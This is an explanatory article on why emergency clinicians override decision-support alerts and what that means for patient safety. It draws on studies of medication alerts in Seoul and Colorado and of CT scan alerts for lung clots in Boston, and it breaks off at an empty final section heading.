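# Why emergency department clinicians override decision-support alerts, and what it does to patients

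## What emergency department alerts are and what it means to override one

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. Hospitals usually build it into the electronic health record, the system in which staff read a patient's history, write notes, and order drugs and tests. An alert is a message the software shows without anyone requesting it. Overriding an alert means seeing it and deciding not to follow it, which emergency department staff often do. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, found that doctors in a large Seoul emergency department overrode 63.77% of drug alerts. That figure alone can't show whether anyone was harmed, because it counts useless and useful warnings together.

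### One patient, from arrival to disposition

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives with a fever and a cough. A nurse sees her first and gives her a triage level, a score for how urgently she needs care. Many US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Most patients are rated near the middle. In *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*, Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) analysed 35,187 visits to three Connecticut emergency departments, where 54% of patients were at level 3 and 35% at level 2. Some hospitals have software that suggests a level, and the nurse accepts it or picks another. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than she is, which can leave her in the waiting room too long. Overtriage means rating her as more urgent than she is, which mostly harms patients who needed the bed more.

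A doctor then examines her and starts ordering tests and drugs. When the doctor enters an antibiotic, the software can check the drug, dose and route against her age, allergies, illnesses and other drugs. An order for a CT scan may prompt a question about whether her risk justifies one. Another program may use her record to score her risk of sepsis, an abnormal response to infection that can damage the organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program at two emergency departments in San Diego, where the alert goes to the nurse.

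The last step is disposition, the decision to discharge, admit or transfer the patient. In the Connecticut visits, 63% of patients went home and 28% were admitted. A prediction tool at this stage might estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate or return if she leaves.

"Overriding" covers fairly different acts. A nurse who chooses level 2 when the software suggested 3 replaces that suggestion with their own judgment, while a doctor who completes an order despite an allergy warning goes ahead with a decision they had already made.

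### Rules, predictions and how they appear on screen

A rule-based alert fires when the record meets a condition set in advance, for example when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose chart lists a penicillin allergy. Anyone can follow the reasoning, but the rule can use only what is in the record, and the listed allergy might have been just an upset stomach in 1985. The Seoul system did not use laboratory results, so its dose warnings could not account for a blood test of kidney function.

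A machine-learning alert comes from a model trained on past patients' records. The model gives each new patient a score, and the hospital picks a cut-off above which the score triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of affected patients who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of unaffected patients who don't. Lowering the cut-off catches more affected patients but also flags more unaffected ones. Developers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that the model ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Because AUC describes the ranking over all possible cut-offs, a nurse can't use it to work out how many of today's alerts will be false.

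Alerts can also be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert requires an answer before the clinician can continue working. A passive one is an icon, a flag or a line of text that the clinician can ignore. Yoo's hospital chose a mostly passive display, with messages appearing in line as the doctor filled in the order.

Passive alerts take less time and are easier to miss. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals, not specifically in emergency departments. One called alerts "just part of the furniture". Alerts that require a response can also go unread. Several of the doctors cancelled an alert because they recognised its title, colour or layout.

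### Override, non-use and late response

Non-use means not opening or not answering a tool, so the clinician never considers its advice. It needs a different remedy from an override, because better advice won't help if nobody reads it. A late response differs from both. For example, a doctor might dismiss a sepsis alert at two o'clock and start antibiotics at four, once a blood result comes back. A log of the first click would count this as an override, even though the treatment record shows a two-hour delay.

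Hospital data often don't show whether a clinician read an alert before overriding it. Researchers in Seoul used an algorithm to infer overrides from doctors' orders. For most alert types, an override meant that the doctor completed the order without adjusting it. For a dose alert, it meant leaving the dose-related parts of the order unchanged, and for a drug interaction alert, it meant ordering both drugs. Two clinicians checked a sample, and the algorithm reached an accuracy of 0.95 against their review. That is good evidence that it classified the orders correctly, but a doctor who never noticed the line of alert text would still count as having overridden it. In San Diego, nurses closed about 5.9% of sepsis alerts without acknowledging them, and they may or may not have read those alerts first.

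The override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number shown. Anyone reporting it needs to state which alerts they counted, because a hospital that adds a thousand trivial warnings can raise its rate even if its doctors respond to serious ones as they did before.

"Repeatedly" overriding alerts can mean three things. The same alert may keep appearing for one patient, say each time somebody reorders her painkiller, so ten dismissals may reflect one decision. A doctor may also dismiss the same kind of alert for patient after patient, which points to a bad rule or a bad habit. Or the doctor may respond to alerts less often as a shift goes on or as the months pass. Suppressing duplicates would fix the repeated painkiller alert but do little about this decline in responses.

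### When dismissing an alert is the right decision

Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. If 2% of 1,000 emergency patients have the condition, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce about 16 true alerts and 98 false ones.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
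| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 98 false alerts are 10% of the 980 unaffected patients. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is 16 divided by 114, or 14%. If the condition affected 10% of patients, the same tool would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, for a PPV of 47%. The same tool can therefore have a much higher PPV in a very sick population than in a general waiting room.

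Whether a 14% chance that a patient has a condition justifies treatment depends on B, the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H, the harm of treating one who doesn't. If p is the probability that this patient has the condition, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The expected benefit is larger when p exceeds H/(H + B), which is the action threshold.

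If the benefit of treatment (B) is four times the harm (H), the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A 14% alert falls below that, so dismissing it is right. Treating everyone in 100 such alerts would gain 14 × 4 = 56 units and lose 86. If B is nine times H, the threshold drops to 10% and dismissal is wrong, because treating everyone would gain 126 units for the same loss of 86. The break-even point is a benefit a little over six times the harm. Two sensible doctors could disagree about the same alert because they weigh a missed infection and an unnecessary antibiotic differently.

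The threshold for acting on an alert also depends on the action. A blood test does little harm, so its threshold is low, and an alert that doesn't justify treatment may still justify a test.

The 14% is also an average over everyone the tool flags, whereas the doctor can examine the individual patient. Suppose the examination turns up a sign that is three times as common among flagged patients who have the condition as among flagged patients who don't. The odds move from 16:98 to 48:98, and the probability rises to 33%, above both thresholds. If the sign is instead three times as common among those without the condition, the probability falls to about 5%, below both. Being able to revise the probability in this way seems to be the main argument for leaving the decision with clinicians, provided that they examine the patient.

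An override is appropriate if later expert review judges it clinically correct. Reviewers have to judge the decision rather than the outcome. If 14% of the patients an alert flags have the condition, a doctor who correctly overrides every one of those alerts will still dismiss an affected patient about one time in seven.

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to treat overrides as system failures. Writing about chronic care, they sort overrides by cause. The clinician may know something that the record lacks, or may weigh the same facts differently. A local protocol may take precedence, or the clinician may lack the time, staff, skill or confidence to carry out the advice. They also point out that a clinician who accepts nearly every recommendation may not be exercising judgment.

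Sorting the reasons for overrides is useful, but the argument fits emergency care less well. A doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it hasn't expressed a view about the patient. Clinicians also don't label their reasons this way, so someone has to infer them, and the framework's specific predictions have not yet been validated.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts, caused by the alerts' number, repetition or irrelevance. People who use the term usually have in mind clinicians dismissing alerts unread. A high override rate doesn't establish alert fatigue, because the alerts may have been poor from the start and clinicians may have overridden them at that rate all along.

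Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two competing explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and so ignore useful alerts along with useless ones. If this is right, acceptance should be lower where there are more alerts, more work or more complicated patients. The other is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure itself makes clinicians respond less. In that case, they should accept a new alert most often in its first months and less often afterwards.

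The data came from primary care, which limits what they show about emergency departments. They cover 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013, and include about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 alerts on drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and 0.0% of the drug alerts, rounded to one decimal place.

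Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. By that estimate, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its starting level. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year). Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference to acceptance.

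The researchers tracked six newly launched reminders to look for desensitisation. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

The results favour overload, or at least the part of it that concerns too many uninformative alerts, but this conclusion is tentative. An overridden reminder may remain due and fire again, so frequent overriding could cause repeats as well as result from them. Visits per year are a crude measure of workload and miss short busy periods, and the researchers had no data on interruptions or time pressure. Six reminders is also a small sample, especially among clinicians who already received thousands a year and may have stopped paying attention long before. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of alerts about recruiting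 patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

They also raise the possibility of probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it is correct, even if they are neither exhausted nor numb to it. With a PPV of 14%, clinicians would act on roughly one alert in seven. This may feel well calibrated to them, but if they chose those alerts at random, they would catch only about two of the 16 true cases in the example above.

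The Australian interviews make a single explanation seem even less likely. Some doctors described growing complacent, being shaken by an error, and then becoming complacent again. Others were worn out by alerts that took effort to interpret. Many did not feel fatigued by the alerts they cancelled at a glance, which is a problem for any study that uses fast dismissal to measure fatigue.

### The work that an alert interrupts

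Emergency doctors work under pressures that the primary care data could not capture, including frequent interruptions. Published rates range from 4.0 interruptions an hour (*Emergency department physicians’ distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow*) to 12.5 an hour (*Emergency physician use of cognitive strategies to manage interruptions*). The second study observed 18 doctors in three academic departments, who turned to the interruption immediately 75.4% of the time. According to a summary from the American College of Emergency Physicians, *New study offers tips for physicians to better manage interruptions* (2017), 44.5% of the interruptions came during computer work and 87.2% were staff approaching in person. Devices and pages were counted in a catch-all category that made up 2.5%. An alert therefore competes for the doctor's attention with colleagues at the desk, and the doctor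 usually turns to the colleague.

Counts of interruptions depend heavily on definitions. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, including one in which staff estimated 53.5 individual interruptions per shift while observers counted 4.26. The review also found that some interruptions are useful because colleagues use them to pass on information or prevent a mistake, which is also the purpose of an alert.

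Only one of the 19 studies, *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018), measured errors directly. The researchers shadowed 36 doctors in a Sydney emergency department for 120 hours. The doctors were interrupted 7.9 times an hour overall and 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. Clinical prescribing errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, were 2.82 times as frequent when someone interrupted the task. The estimate is based on 27 clinical errors, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (1.23 to 6.49), and the doctors were writing on paper charts. Even so, software alerts that interrupt prescribing could plausibly cause errors as well as prevent them.

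Emergency physicians also manage many patients at once. In *Work interrupted*, an older comparison of emergency and primary care, they spent 37.5 minutes of each hour managing three or more patients concurrently, compared with 0.9 minutes for primary care physicians. *Predictors of Emergency Physician Productivity in a National Emergency Medicine Group* (2025) found an average of 1.94 patients per hour across 234,146 shifts in US departments, but patients accumulate because they stay for hours. *Emergency physicians' active patient queues*, a study of three community hospitals, found that doctors who choose their own pace tend to take new patients until they reach a stable number of patients.

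Much of the rest is screen time. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, watched 20 doctors at one urban hospital in 2019. The median doctor spent 34.1% of the shift at the computer and 26.9% with patients. Computer use, including work after the shift, came to 29.8 minutes per scheduled hour.

In Connecticut, Iscoe and colleagues found that senior doctors spent a median of 6.82 minutes per patient in the record, including 3.72 on documentation, 1.05 on reviewing the record and 0.60 on entering orders. These figures exclude juniors, who enter many of the orders. Even so, a warning that takes 20 seconds to read would take up more than half of the median 36 seconds that senior doctors spent on ordering.

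### The wrong moment and the wrong person

A correct alert can appear when the clinician is not in a position to use it. Many alerts fire when a clinician opens the chart. One of the Australian doctors said that they open a chart with a specific goal, and that updating the patient's resuscitation plan is not a priority at that moment. The doctor reasonably dismisses the alert, but may not remember it when there is time to act on it.

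Responsibility for a patient can also pass from one doctor to another during a visit. In the Connecticut visits, senior doctors handed over 38.8% of patients to a colleague. If the first doctor answers an alert, the second may never learn of it, or may get the same alert again without knowing why the first dismissed it. Junior doctors in Newton's study complained of alerts that did not fit their role, and some said that nobody had taught them how to respond.

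The San Diego hospitals addressed this by sending the sepsis alert to nurses instead of doctors. Boussina and colleagues reasoned that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and will miss an alert that appears only in an open chart, whereas nurses open charts frequently. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" in about 55% of cases. This solves the problem of the unopened chart, but the nurse then has to find the doctor, often interrupting them. If the doctor decides against treatment, the alert log still shows only the nurse's response.

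## Medication alerts in emergency departments in Seoul and Colorado

The San Diego sepsis alert reaches the doctor through a nurse, but a drug alert goes directly to the person writing the order, usually before they have finished typing it. Responses to drug alerts are therefore easier to trace, by checking whether the order changed.

### From order to alert

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors order drugs at the Seoul hospital where Yoo and colleagues did their study. The doctor selects the patient, confirms the diagnosis, searches for a drug and enters its route, dose and duration. Doctors usually repeat this for several drugs before finalising the order. The software runs its checks after the doctor chooses a drug and before the doctor finalises the order.

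The software checks for allergies and interactions with the patient's other drugs. A duplication check triggers an alert when the patient already has an order for the same drug or a closely related one. A dose check compares the amount with limits in a commercial database. If the 70-year-old with a fever takes a blood thinner and has a recorded penicillin allergy, a single antibiotic order could set off two alerts.

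Seoul's in-line messages, unlike pop-ups, don't require the doctor to click a button or give a reason for overriding. They are coloured by seriousness (red for the most serious, then orange, then blue) and disappear if the doctor revises the order as recommended. A doctor who disagrees can keep typing, so the hospital has no record of the reason.

### Which alerts the Seoul doctors overrode

Yoo and colleagues analysed these alerts from July 2016 to December 2017, when 611 physicians handled 101,186 visits and entered 748,339 drug orders. The software issued 102,887 alerts, or 13.75 for every 100 orders, and the physicians overrode 65,616 of them (63.77%). About two-thirds of the alerts were about doses, and physicians overrode 65.3% of those, so the overall rate mostly reflects dose alerts. Interaction alerts, the subject of much of the research on other hospital departments, made up only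 1.4% of alerts.

Only 41 of the 611 physicians belonged to emergency medicine, but they received about half of the alerts. The others, including paediatricians and surgeons, also treated patients in the emergency department. Residents, who are doctors still training in a specialty, received 90% of all alerts. Each resident received about 261 on average, compared with 17 for each senior (faculty) physician.

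The researchers identified 21 statistically significant risk factors for overriding and reported them as odds ratios. The odds are the number of overridden alerts divided by the number of accepted ones. They were about 64 to 36, or 1.75, for patients with a fever and about 86 to 14, or 6.4, for patients with a cut. The odds for a cut were therefore 3.63 times the odds for a fever, or 3.43 times after adjustment for the other factors. Doctors were only about 1.4 times as likely to override an alert for a patient with a cut, since they overrode about 86% of those alerts and 64% of the alerts for patients with a fever.

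| Factor | Compared with | Override rate | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (laceration) | Fever | 86.4% | 3.43 (2.98–3.95) |
| Facial injury | Fever | 80.2% | 2.18 (1.76–2.70) |
| Blood in the stool | Fever | 68.3% | 2.00 (1.84–2.18) |
| Dizziness | Fever | 67.1% | 1.65 (1.52–1.79) |
| Nausea or vomiting | Fever | 49.4% | 0.70 (0.61–0.80) |
| Least urgent triage level (5) | Level 3 | 68.6% | 1.23 (1.15–1.32) |
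| Most urgent triage level (1) | Level 3 | 57.1% | 0.82 (0.74–0.91) |
| Senior physician | Resident | 55.9% | 0.73 (0.66–0.81) |
| Stomach or bowel drug | Neuromuscular drug | 55.3% | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) |
| Allergy alert | Duplication alert | 51.9% | 0.54 (0.46–0.62) |
| Alert about the patient's sex | Duplication alert | 48.0% | 0.43 (0.33–0.56) |

The largest odds ratios were for the patient's complaint, especially injuries. This may be because doctors treat cuts with the same few drugs many times a week and already know what the warning will be. Cuts accounted for fewer than 2% of all alerts, so they have little effect on the overall rate. The result for blood in the stool is odder, because its odds ratio was only 1.23 before adjustment. These patients probably receive many stomach drugs, whose alerts doctors override relatively rarely, and this would hide the difference before adjustment.

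Doctors overrode fewer alerts for the sickest patients. They may have been more careful with these patients, or the alerts may have been right more often, and the data don't show which. The finding on seniority is also ambiguous. Senior physicians overrode alerts least, and Yoo and colleagues conclude that even experienced physicians need the software's help. But senior physicians received under 2% of the alerts. They may have entered orders mainly for unusual patients, and they had seen far fewer useless warnings than the residents had.

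Cha and colleagues found some support for that last explanation. They followed 993 doctors across the whole hospital over the same 18 months and found that overriding began to increase after about a year. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the increase was larger among trainees and doctors who received more alerts. This looks like alert fatigue, although the doctors may also have learned which alerts they could safely skip.

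### Whether the Seoul alerts were worth following

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined whether doctors were right to override later alerts in the same emergency department, which by then used a different drug database. Between August 2019 and June 2020, the software issued 39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders. The researchers picked 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, such as dose warnings for the heartburn drug esomeprazole and kidney warnings for the antibiotic ceftriaxone. They left out interaction alerts and drew 382 cases at random from the rest.

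A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then reviewed the patients' records. They judged whether each alert suited the patient's condition and, separately, whether the doctor had responded correctly.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers couldn't judge the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 | 6 | 354 |
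| Total | 21 | 355 | 6 | 382 |

Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant, while 353 of the doctors' responses (92.4%) were appropriate. In nearly all of those responses, the doctors ignored an alert that didn't apply. Park and colleagues blame the fixed rules, which took too little account of the individual patient.

More worryingly, doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, slightly more than half. They followed 46% of the relevant alerts and about 2% of the irrelevant ones, so their responses weren't random. Park's team suspects that doctors who have dismissed hundreds of useless alerts dismiss useful ones out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) offers the same explanation for allergy alerts.

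The study also showed a problem with the earlier override rate. A doctor may delete an order when an alert appears and then enter the same order again, and Park and colleagues counted re-entry within 48 hours as an override. The hospital's log had classed 182 of the 382 cases as not overridden, but the review found 355 overrides in total, so at least 155 of those 182 must have been overrides.

Yoo and colleagues calculated their override rate of 63.77% from logs alone, so it is probably too low. If the same share of their "accepted" alerts had been overrides as in Park's study, the true rate would be about 95%. That is probably an overestimate, because Park's team deliberately chose alerts that doctors tended to override. Still, the likely undercount weakens the suggestion by Yoo's team that the unobtrusive design might explain their unusually low rate. They also had no comparison group with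 pop-ups.

The figures on appropriateness call for some caution. The sample can't represent all the department's alerts, because the team chose alerts that were likely to be irrelevant. The reviewers also disagreed a lot before resolving their differences in discussion. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for the alerts and only 0.28 for the doctors' responses. Without recorded reasons, the reviewers had to infer each doctor's reasoning from the chart. A different panel could easily have counted 10 missed alerts or 20.

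### Opioid alerts in Colorado

*Clinically Inconsequential Alerts* (Genco, Forster and colleagues, 2016) examined whether overriding alerts about opioid painkillers harmed patients. Neither Seoul study followed patients to check for harm from overrides. The University of Colorado team reviewed the charts of 4,581 adults who came to a large academic emergency department on every fifth day between September 2012 and January 2013. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for clinicians, reports 4,692 opioid alerts. Clinicians overrode 96.3% of the opioid alerts.

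Fourteen patients (0.31%) had an adverse drug event (an injury from a drug), and opioids caused eight of the 14 events. The reviewers judged that the alerts could not have prevented any of them. Clinicians accepted 46 alerts that averted potential adverse events in 38 patients. That is about 123 alerts for each event prevented (4,692 alerts divided by 38 patients).

The finding of no harm from overrides is reassuring, but the sample is small for such a rare outcome. When a study finds no cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the event rate at three divided by the number of patients, here about one in 1,500. At that rate, a department roughly the size of Seoul's, with 80,000 visits a year, could have as many as 50 preventable events in that time, and a study of this size might still find none.

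The 38 averted events are harder to interpret because nobody can observe whether an injury would have followed if a clinician had ignored the alert. Clinicians accepted 3.7% of the opioid alerts, or about 170. If the 46 useful alerts were all among these, then about a quarter of accepted alerts prevented a potential injury, while some 4,500 overridden alerts led to no preventable injury. Either the clinicians were remarkably good at identifying the alerts that mattered, or the reviewers were generous about what counted as a potential event, or both.

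*AHRQ PSNet's Clinically inconsequential alerts* (2016), a note on a US government patient-safety site, compares the 123 alerts to a "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must be treated for one to benefit. By that standard, 123 may not be so bad. At ten seconds each, 123 alerts take about 20 minutes, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing an injury. The greater harm would come if the other 122 led clinicians to stop reading alerts. Genco, who shadowed physicians and asked them what an alert was for, told the trade outlet HCB News that "they had no idea."

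Clinicians seem to override opioid alerts more often than most. In the Colorado study, they were 1.35 times as likely to override an opioid alert as another drug alert, and 2.24 times as likely when it was an allergy alert. Allergy lists are a large part of the problem. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals, where the override rate had reached 89.7% by 2013. Of the recorded reactions, 38.2% were side effects such as an upset stomach rather than immune reactions.

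More recently, Bates, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Allergy alerting and overrides for opioid analogues across two health systems*. Only 29.3% of the overridden alerts were for reactions that were truly immune-mediated, which explains why doctors get used to dismissing them. But that is still too many for doctors to dismiss every alert without checking what the reaction was.

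### The reasons doctors record

Some systems require clinicians to give a reason for each override, which researchers can then study. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected these reasons from 23 studies, nearly all of them outside emergency departments. For allergy alerts, doctors often said that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For interaction alerts, they also said they would adjust the dose. Some dose alerts depended on the patient's weight, which the record didn't contain. Some duplication alerts fired because a patient was switching from one drug to another, or needed two strengths of the same drug.

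Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients in 2020 (about 92%). The physicians selected "will monitor as recommended" as their reason for 33.0% of the overrides, "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27.1%, and the patient's existing tolerance of the combination for 25.7%. They gave no reason for 13.0%. They selected the lack of a reasonable alternative in only 13 cases.

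The first two reasons account for 60% of the overrides, and taken literally, neither is a disagreement with the alert. A doctor who keeps both drugs and orders the recommended blood test has followed the advice, but the log still records an override. The Medina study didn't check whether the doctors did the monitoring, and "will monitor" may just be the quickest way to dismiss the alert.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, also found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding alerts and that such answers revealed little about alert fatigue. A promise to monitor is especially weak in an emergency department, where the doctor may go off shift or send the patient home a few hours later.

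### Emergency departments compared with whole hospitals

The best-known hospital-wide figures come from a 2018 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, which covered three years of inpatient alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Livernois reports in *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients* that clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplication alerts, and that about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The appropriate share was 98% for duplication alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts and 82.5% for alerts suggesting a drug from the hospital's preferred list, but only 2.2% for alerts about kidney function.

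Poly and colleagues found similar variation across their 23 studies. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides judged appropriate was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, 43.9% to 88.8% for dose alerts, 27% to 87.5% for kidney alerts, and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, presumably because they could compare the doctor's stated reason with criteria written in advance. That agreement doesn't help much in comparing studies whose teams wrote different criteria.

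It isn't clear that emergency doctors override more alerts than their colleagues. One of Poly's studies found that they overrode 94% of interaction alerts, compared with 57% on general wards. In Seoul, the emergency department's override rate was 63.77%, close to the 61.9% that Cha and colleagues found for the whole hospital. The Seoul figures cover mostly dose alerts, which may be about equally irrelevant in every department. Interaction alerts may matter less in an emergency department because patients often need only one or two doses, though none of these studies tested that.

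In the newest pooled estimate, which covers drug interaction alerts across care settings, O'Sullivan and colleagues found an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% between studies. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

One emergency department used a narrower kind of alert, and physicians overrode it much less often than in the other emergency department studies. The review *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* (2025) describes this system, by Terrell and colleagues, which recommended a specific dose when a patient's kidneys worked too poorly for the usual one. It covered only selected drugs and produced 73 alerts in the intervention group. In 31 cases (42%) the physician did not reduce the dose appropriately. Those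 patients got an unsuitable dose, and Nanji's inpatient clinicians were almost always wrong to override this type of alert, so an override rate of 42% here may be worse for patients than one of 96% on opioid alerts.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure of safety

The reviewers judged about 40% of overrides inappropriate across all types of alert. In Livernois's headline, 75% of overrides "pose harm to patients", but in the article that figure applies only to certain types. An inappropriate override does not always injure the patient, because many patients tolerate a drug they should not have received, yet reports on overriding often treat a high rate as a danger in itself.

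The Seoul review shows why the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well doctors respond to alerts. If 28 of 382 alerts are relevant, a doctor who makes no mistakes will follow those 28 and override the other 354, for an override rate of 92.7%. The real doctors' rate was 92.9%, even though they missed 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The two rates were close because the doctors also followed eight irrelevant alerts and the reviewers couldn't classify six other cases. A hospital that pushed these doctors to accept more alerts might have ended up with more patients on the wrong dose.

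Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at risk even where most overrides are sensible. The trade outlet EHRIntelligence reported on a study in which clinicians overrode all 42,195 alerts. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate when the alert recommended a different dose, and 76.5% when it recommended against the drug. They also found five adverse drug events, four of which followed inappropriate overrides. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for adverse drug events, and all five reported more of them with inappropriate overrides.

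Alert systems are better judged by whether prescribing improves when they are on than by how often clinicians override them. The 2025 review of kidney-dosing software also covers an older hospital system, by Chertow and colleagues, that suggested doses and intervals for inpatients with reduced kidney function. Only 15% of its 97,151 alerts led to a change in the order through the software. Yet 67% of prescriptions had an appropriate dose while the system was on, compared with 54% in the control periods, and 59% had an appropriate frequency, compared with 35%.

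## Alerts against unnecessary CT scans for lung clots in Boston

In the Seoul and Colorado studies, reviewers had to judge from charts whether a doctor was right to override a drug alert, and the Seoul reviewers often disagreed. Alerts about CT scans for lung clots allow a more direct check, because a doctor who overrides one goes ahead with the scan, which shows whether the patient had a clot.

### The score, the blood test and the alert

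A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot, usually from a leg vein, that has lodged in a lung artery. It can kill, and its symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, have many other causes. Doctors look for it with CT pulmonary angiography, a scan that uses injected dye to show the lung arteries. Zhang, Rameau and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, cite a 14% risk of kidney injury from the dye and a lifetime risk of radiation-induced cancer of up to 2.76%. The kidney figure is probably too high, because very sick patients' kidneys often get worse even without the dye.

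D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a clot. A normal blood level makes an embolism very unlikely in a patient already at low risk. A raised level is only weak evidence of one, because pregnancy, infection, cancer and old age also raise it.

Doctors can use the Wells score to decide who is at low risk. It has seven items:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 |
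| Embolism at least as likely as any other diagnosis | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 |
| Immobile for three days, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 |
| Previous clot in a leg vein or the lungs | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Active cancer | 1 |

A patient with more than 4 points should go straight to the scan. Anyone with 4 or fewer should have the D-dimer test first, and a scan only if the level is raised. Suppose the 70-year-old with a fever and a cough has a heart rate of 110. She scores 1.5, so she needs the D-dimer test. But the second item is purely the doctor's opinion, and if her doctor thinks an embolism is at least as likely as pneumonia, she scores 4.5 and needs the scan.

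Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston introduced decision-support software for CT scans for lung clots in its emergency department in August 2007. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Decision Support Cuts CT Pulmonary Angiography Orders*, the department's use of these scans had risen from 14.5 to 26.4 per 1,000 patients in under four years. When a doctor ordered a scan, the software calculated the patient's Wells score and suggested a D-dimer test if the score was 4 or lower. The doctor could still order the scan.

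### What the overridden scans found

Zihao Yan and colleagues reported in the journal *Radiology* on every such scan in the department from January 2011 to August 2013, a total of 2,993 scans of 2,655 patients. They set out to learn whether the doctors' clinical judgment in overriding the software "is warranted", as quoted in Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding*.

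Doctors ordered 589 of the scans (19.7%) against the advice. The patient had a low score in all of these cases, with no D-dimer test in 563 and a normal D-dimer in the other 26.

| | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,404 | 589 |
| Scans that found a clot | 270 | 25 |
| Yield | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Scans per clot found | 8.9 | 23.6 |

The odds of finding a clot were 25 to 564 when doctors overrode the advice and 270 to 2,134 when they followed it. These counts give an odds ratio of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.53). After Yan's team adjusted for differences in the patients' risk factors, the odds were 51.3% lower with an override, an odds ratio of about 0.49, so those differences explain only part of the gap.

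The 19.7% is a share of scans, not of alerts, so it isn't an override rate in the usual sense. The data omit cases where a doctor saw the alert, ordered the blood test, got a normal result and cancelled the scan, which makes 19.7% too high as an estimate of the override rate. But the data also include scans of high-scoring patients, which never triggered an alert, and counting those makes the estimate too low, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 19.7%.

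Medical Xpress' *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017) notes that one author had financial ties to Medicalis, which sold decision-support software for imaging. This is a potential conflict of interest, although a scan result is hard to bias.

### Whether the doctors were wrong

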